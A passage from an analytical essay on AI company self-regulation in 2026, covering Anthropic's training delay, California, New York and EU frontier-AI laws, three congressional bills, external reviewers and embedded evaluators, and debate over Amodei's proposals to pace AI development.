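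Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave a more general reason why restraint might benefit a company. Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and he said those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, a company that pauses may fall behind its competitors but also lead some of them to imitate it. But Amodei also thought the leading company had the most influence of this kind, which gives Anthropic a reason not to pause for long. He also called a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

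Accounts differ on how much the delay mattered. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on the LessWrong post added that moving researchers away from building models was also a sacrifice. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gave an estimate from the model used by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. It

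 put the median delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is small partly because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Lifland and Amodei may both be right, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead while giving the world very little extra time.

This is far from Wiblin's scenario. If a company is three months, or 13 weeks, ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up about 46% of its lead. That is a real sacrifice, but the company is still ahead when it resumes. If it instead has to wait two years for better security while its rival keeps going at the same pace, it loses its lead after 13 weeks and falls further behind for the other 91. The November delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will give up some of a lead for safety, but little evidence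 of whether it would accept losing the lead altogether.

The delay is also evidence that Anthropic is willing to pause, not that it is obliged to. Amodei presented it as a decision to hold Anthropic to a higher standard and did not say that the RSP required it. He also did not set as firm a condition for restarting as version 1.0 of the RSP, which required the next level's security measures to be in place. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but Anthropic would make that judgment itself, just as it will decide in January whether it has made enough progress to begin pretraining.

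## Whether law and outside evaluators can replace good faith

Joseph hoped that lawmakers would learn from company policies and that competent auditors would eventually appear. By December 2026, California, New York and the European Union had turned parts of a scaling policy into legal duties, and outside evaluators had started work inside Anthropic. But the two state laws mostly require a company to follow rules it writes itself, and the outside evaluators cannot force Anthropic to stop.

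### Laws already passed

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, what safeguards it applies and how it secures its model weights. It must also follow the framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

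Under SB 53, a company that ignored its published framework would now be breaking the law, which partly answers the complaint that Anthropic's promises weren't legally binding. But the company still chooses its thresholds and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore would not have prevented an amendment like the one that removed the pause commitment. The law also may not cover every promise in the RSP, which Anthropic still calls voluntary. Where SB 53 defines catastrophic risk differently from the RSP, Anthropic addresses it in separate compliance documents.

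Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also makes large developers publish and follow their own frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill that legislators first passed would have set a state rule banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with Hochul.

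The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks they pose to the public. A code of practice published in July 2025 offers a voluntary way to show compliance, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Each signatory writes its own framework and decides how much risk is acceptable, but the framework must cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must not proceed with a model that fails their own risk criteria, and they must usually bring in independent evaluators.

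Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who breach the Act and make them restrict or withdraw a model. These powers cover only the European market, so they would not stop an American company from training a dangerous model at home and using it there.

These laws fit Karnofsky's observation that governments find it easier to require what developers already do. The proposals in Congress would ask for more.

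### The three bills in Congress

None of the three main bills is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ mainly in who would do the testing and how the government would use its power.

| Bill | Who tests the models | How the government could block one | Stage |
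|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The regulator could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Led by a Democrat, Lori Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A company would need approval before each release of an advanced model | Introduced on 3 December by a Democrat, Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators placed inside companies | The Commerce Secretary could refuse a release or issue an emergency order to halt | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |

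The SAFE AI Act is furthest from self-regulation, because models would have to meet standards set by the government. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve, which Hashim and colleagues thought could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. One sponsor, Sara Jacobs, said that "No industry gets to police itself" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But apart from the emergency orders, most of the bill would take 18 months to take effect, and with one Republican backer it is far from having a majority.

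The debate had still moved quickly. In July the original FRONTIER Act proposed uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). After the summer's incidents, a coalition including Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the Senate asking for standards set by "the government, not AI companies", with mandatory independent audits. The coalition also asked Congress to let states go further, which all three bills now do.

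The White House has also acted without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues wrote that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases, and that a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An administration can drop an informal practice much more easily than it can repeal a statute.

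### What an outside reviewer can do at Anthropic

Auditing has developed more slowly than law. In version 3.4 of its RSP, effective July 2026, Anthropic wrote that there were still "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing its Risk Reports, and called its own attempt an experiment. Joseph had described the same gap two years earlier.

Anthropic chooses the reviewer, but it must consult its board and get the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work cannot have close personal ties to anyone there. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on companies like itself. It gives reviewers the full Risk Report except for what it must withhold for legal reasons, though it can divide the sections among several reviewers. It asks them to publish their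 assessment within 30 days, including whether they agree with Anthropic's reasoning and with the redactions in the public version. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish any criticism.

A bad review does not force Anthropic to do anything. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. The board sees the report after those two have approved it, and reviewers receive it at about the same time, so their review will usually arrive after the decision. The board and the Trust must give their own approval only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create similar risks.

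Anthropic can also avoid a full review in many cases, because one is mandatory only if the public report leaves out important information and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. One sign of dramatic acceleration is a doubling in the rate of AI progress. METR, which agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, found in November that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

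That may not be as close to the threshold as it sounds. Anthropic specified in July that progress must actually be speeding up, not just be much faster than it would have been without AI tools. The company admitted that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". An outsider can therefore supply the measurement, while Anthropic decides whether it triggers an outside review. Since April, the Trust has been able to request a review regardless, which is a useful safeguard if it is willing to use it.

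The RSP also provides for a third party to check, roughly once a year, whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This check would catch a skipped step but not a bad judgement about danger.

### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer who reads a finished report depends on what the company put in it. Amodei conceded this about Anthropic's own reports in September, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singled out that line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. As a remedy, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a team from a body such as METR work inside the company, with ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. He compared this to the government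 supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for others, and the evaluators had begun work by November.

This is a large improvement on 2024, when Wiblin could not point to any outsider who would know if Anthropic had run its tests badly. But Anthropic's evaluators work at its invitation, without the regulatory authority that bank supervisors have. In its letter to the Senate, the coalition made the same complaint about voluntary transparency, saying it reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". If an evaluator concluded that a model was too dangerous to train, Anthropic could disagree and train it anyway.

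The best reply is that publishing findings makes it harder for a company to carry on. Employees, customers and lawmakers can all react to a bad report, and a company would find it awkward to expel the evaluator who wrote it. Some evidence suggests that outside findings influence executives. One of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down was the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, and his essay cited METR's investigation of it. But that investigation concerned a competitor, and nobody has yet seen Anthropic accept a large loss because an evaluator told it to. Reputation is also a weaker restraint when a company believes it will be left behind if it stops, which was Wiblin's original worry.

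### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

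The public accounts do not show who was right. A company can have good reasons to control how staff share secrets, even with an evaluator it works with. But if employees cannot tell which conversations might get them fired, they will probably say less, and an evaluator with broad formal access could still miss what they know.

The law only partly protects staff who report safety concerns. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or the appropriate people inside the company. Those recipients do not include private evaluators such as METR. Anthropic's current RSP fixes a flaw in its older reporting rules by sending complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns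 publicly.

### Anthropic's move towards binding rules

Anthropic's leaders now want the law to do much more than they did in 2024. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the company had once feared early laws would create pointless paperwork and miss the most important risks. It had therefore supported transparency laws, including SB 53, RAISE and a similar law in Illinois, to gather evidence for better rules later. Joseph gave a similar reason for not regulating immediately, but left open when the waiting should end. Amodei thought that time had come, and cited the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview as proof that the risks were real.

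He proposed treating advanced models like aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, subject to protections against political favouritism.

A draft bill that leaked in October was much weaker. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic had been circulating it to lawmakers. Evaluators could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would not have had to defer to the department or the evaluators. The draft would also have overridden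 the main state laws on frontier AI. However, its provisions on company security and automated research were stronger than FRONTIER's. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

Amodei's essay of 30 November moved back towards strong regulation. He proposed five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
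- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models.
- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A much stronger model could not help build the next one for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.
- The government would pace the frontier by holding back models whose abilities outran improvements in safety and security.

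The government could block training and internal use as well as public releases, which goes beyond Amodei's June proposal. He also wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed weakening companies' existing liability for harm. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed on both points, though he still considered Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate".

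The waiting period is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can check the results. As an experiment, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for each new model that advances the frontier, which is between 16% and 23% of the wait Amodei recommended for everyone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver should stop rather than slow down slightly.

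Lifland was less critical. His group estimated from a model that 14-day waits, kept up throughout the period of rapid AI progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that 60-day waits would delay it by about two months. So the trial may do some good, and it gives Anthropic practice, but the gap between 14 and 60 days is a fair measure of how much more a company will recommend for everyone than adopt alone.

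### The case against Amodei's plan

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic already employs many safety specialists and hosts evaluators, so a law requiring both would cost it relatively little and could burden smaller rivals. Legislators have tried to avoid this by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue, but Lawfare noted that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the costs. The charge is less convincing against Amodei's support for liability and stricter state laws, because both expose Anthropic to more risk.

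Dave Karpf, a scholar of politics and technology, has argued that a leading firm should not design its own restraints. His objection is harder to answer because it applies even if Amodei is sincere. The leaked draft is good evidence for it, since the detailed legal text Anthropic wrote made it harder for the government to stop a company like Anthropic. Lawmakers still need technical knowledge that the labs have, so they cannot ignore what Anthropic tells them. But they can use that evidence and write the restraints themselves, as the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are trying to do.

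The AI Futures Project objects that even good national rules passed by Congress would be too weak. Lifland supported mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and the power to block models, but thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wanted a pause in AI research followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international deal. His group's *How to pace the US frontier* allows that it may be good to start with domestic regulation.

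Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he is more optimistic about what can be done without it. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. American law could provide much of the time needed if he is right. But if Lifland is right, the United States would eventually face the same choice over China that Anthropic faced over its rivals when it dropped the pause commitment.
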